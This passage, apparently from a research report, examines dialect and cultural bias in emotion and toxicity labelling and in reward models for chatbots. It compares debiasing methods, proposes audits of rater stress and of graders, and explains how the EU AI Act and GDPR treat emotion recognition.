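This is below 0.3 only if *w* is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. With weights that match a panel of seven outsiders and three speakers, the dialect reply scores 0.59 and loses. Weights that match the US population would be even less favourable, because African Americans make up less than 30% of it. A panel that accurately represents a country can therefore produce a grader that penalises a minority's speech.

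Other rules have drawbacks too. A developer could require that both groups find a reply calm, but outsiders could then block replies that the dialect's speakers find calm. Using only the speakers' model for users who speak the dialect would protect them better, but the developer would have to ask users about their background or guess it from their writing.

Belay and colleagues describe jury learning, a method Gordon and others introduced in 2022. It models each annotator and combines the predicted votes of a jury whose make-up the developer chooses. The method needs detailed personal information about annotators, such as their race, education and political affiliation, which most emotion datasets lack. The developer has to state the jury's make-up, whereas in a majority vote it depends on who happened to take the annotation job. The method does not determine which jury is right.

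### Correcting labels or correcting the model

Many developers already have a biased dataset and want to repair it without hiring a new panel. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared ways to do this for toxicity labels, using about 86,000 tweets from the larger of Sap and colleagues' two collections.

One method first trains a crude model that receives only a tweet's estimated dialect. Researchers then train the main classifier alongside it, which makes the classifier less likely to rely on dialect, and discard the crude model at the end. Another method keeps only the third of the tweets that are hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that easy tweets often contain misleading shortcuts such as swear words.

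To relabel the data instead, the team used the language model GPT-3 to translate the dialect tweets labelled toxic into White-aligned English. If a classifier classed the translation as harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, about 12 percent.

| Training method | False positive rate on dialect tweets | Flagged tweets, Black authors | Flagged tweets, White authors |
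|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Crude dialect model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling performed best on dialect tweets and narrowed the gap between Black and White authors the most, from 5.4 to 3.7 points. It changed only about 1 percent of labels, so a few systematic errors seem to have caused much of the bias.

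The evidence is thin. The comparison by race used 12,000 tweets from people who had reported their own race, about 9 percent of whom were Black. If Black users wrote about 9 percent of the tweets, the fall from 12.6 to 10.6 percent amounts to about 22 tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 changed labels and agreed with 84 percent of them on average, but the paper does not report whether they speak the dialect. Rewriting can also remove an insult along with the dialect. Zhou and colleagues warn strongly against using the procedure in real systems, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English. They recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect or experts on it.

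Later work mostly supports the preference for better data, though not conclusively. A few correctly labelled dialect texts were enough in Kim and colleagues' easy task, and much of the gain from Think-as-Locals seemed to come from its training data, but the comparison with Latimer was inconclusive. Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct the model instead, but this did not work reliably in side-by-side comparisons. Dorn and colleagues have the anger labels from dialect speakers needed for a direct test, but they used them only to evaluate models, not to retrain a classifier.

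### Recording the raters' working conditions

Information about where raters come from does not cover their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing preference labels for the effects of rater stress. They suspect that people who spend long shifts reading about abuse or suicide come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional reassurance. If so, a chatbot trained on their choices would reassure distressed users too readily.

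The audit would give a model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five replies to each. Software would then measure features such as how early the first reassuring sentence appears. One measure is

(V + 1) / (R + 1),

where V is the number of sentences that affirm the user's feelings and R the number that suggest coping strategies or other help. A reply with four affirming sentences and one suggestion scores 2.5. If the theory is right, scores should be high for distressed users and close to 1 for neutral questions.

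The audit has not been tried. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe only a plan for a pilot study on three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. The pilot would test whether the measures work, but it could not show that tired or distressed raters caused anything, because GPT-4o rather than people rated the new comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training. One measure also relies on the NRC emotion word list, which did poorly on the Los Angeles tweets, so the audit could itself have a dialect bias.

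Testing whether working conditions affect raters' judgments would require records that only companies and their contractors have. These include an anonymous identifier for each rater, the time of each judgment, and the amount of distressing material the rater had recently seen. If a rater's preferences drifted during a shift and recovered after a break, that would be evidence of such an effect. The records could also help separate the effects of stress from those of culture, which are easy to confuse when one contractor employs most of its raters in one country. But they could expose workers to closer surveillance, so companies would need to limit who can see the records.

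### Checking a grader before training on it

A reward model is usually tested by comparing its choices with human labels held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that if the same raters supplied both the training labels and the held-back labels, this test cannot reveal a misreading the raters share.

The remedy is to recruit several reference pools of raters and report the grader's agreement with each pool separately. For each pool, the report should give the number of raters, the raters' agreement with one another, and the grader's false positive and false negative rates. Precision and overall accuracy are not enough, as SpanEmo's results on the dialect showed.

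The cost depends on how small a gap the developer wants to find. A common rule of thumb for comparing two error rates is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *n* is the number of texts needed in each group, *p* the average error rate and *d* the gap. It gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. For false positives, only texts that readers consider free of anger count. SpanEmo's gap between 25 and 60 percent would take about 32 such texts per group. A 10-point gap around an average of 30 percent would take about 340, and a 5-point gap about 1,350. Three readers per text would then mean about 1,000 labels per group for the 10-point gap, plus labels for the texts that turn out to be angry. This is affordable for a large developer but expensive if it has to cover dozens of communities.

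Counterfactual tests on matched texts are a cheaper supplement because they need no new emotion labels. The formula for reinforcement learning shows how large a difference in score is tolerable. If one style always scores lower by *g*, its odds stay within 10 percent of their starting value only if *g* is less than

β × log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105β.

With β at 0.05, the limit is about 0.005 on a 0-to-1 scale. A gap of 0.02 would reduce a style's share from 50 to 40 percent, even though it looks negligible in a table of results. Even this limit is too high for standard GRPO, because it can magnify very small differences.

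Fluent speakers should write the pairs, or at least check them, because reward models that uniformly penalised replies rewritten into dialect by software did not uniformly penalise human-written texts. They should also confirm that both versions express the same emotion. Zhou and colleagues note that replacing a word can change a sentence's meaning in a way that changing its dialect should not.

### What the EU AI Act covers

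Developers can adopt all of these measures voluntarily, and the European Union's rules on emotion recognition might seem to require some of them. The European Commission's *Recital 44* page gives the reasoning behind the strictest rule. A recital explains a law's purpose but is not a rule. Recital 44 expresses serious concern about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because "expression of emotions vary considerably across cultures and situations", and even within one person. It lists limited reliability and generalisability among the main shortcomings and warns of discrimination.

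Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as covering hiring and student admissions. They interpret the exceptions narrowly, so general monitoring for stress or burnout remains banned.

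The Commission's guidelines state that the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, which would exclude text-only classifiers. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice. The guidelines apply the same limit to the ban. However, HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban does cover emotions inferred from keystrokes.

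An employer in the EU may not use AI to detect anger in a call centre worker's voice, but the ban does not stop it from running an emotion classifier on the same worker's chat messages. The ban would also apply to a company that tried to measure its annotators' stress with webcams. It would not cover recording their hours and assignments, because that does not involve inferring emotions from biometric data.

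This interpretation is not quite certain. Article 5(1)(f), as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, doesn't mention biometric data. That limit comes from the recital, the definition and the guidelines, and the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. A court could read the ban more broadly. Even then, the ban would be unlikely to cover a grader that scores a chatbot's replies, because it concerns the emotions of a "natural person", and a chatbot isn't one.

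The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Other systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as one that monitors customers' faces in a shop, count as high-risk and will have to meet requirements, including those on data quality and human oversight. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes biometric emotion recognition, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

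A text classifier can still be high-risk because of how it is used. The same list includes systems that evaluate job applicants and workers, so an employer who ranked applicants by the emotional tone of their letters could face these duties even without using biometric data. The list does not include scoring a chatbot's replies during training, and none of the Act's emotion rules requires a developer to check a grader used this way for dialect or cultural bias.

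Data protection law may cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the results as ordinary personal data and did not rely on the stricter rules for biometric data. By the same reasoning, the GDPR could apply to an emotion score for an identifiable customer's written complaint, but probably not to a score for a chatbot's answer.
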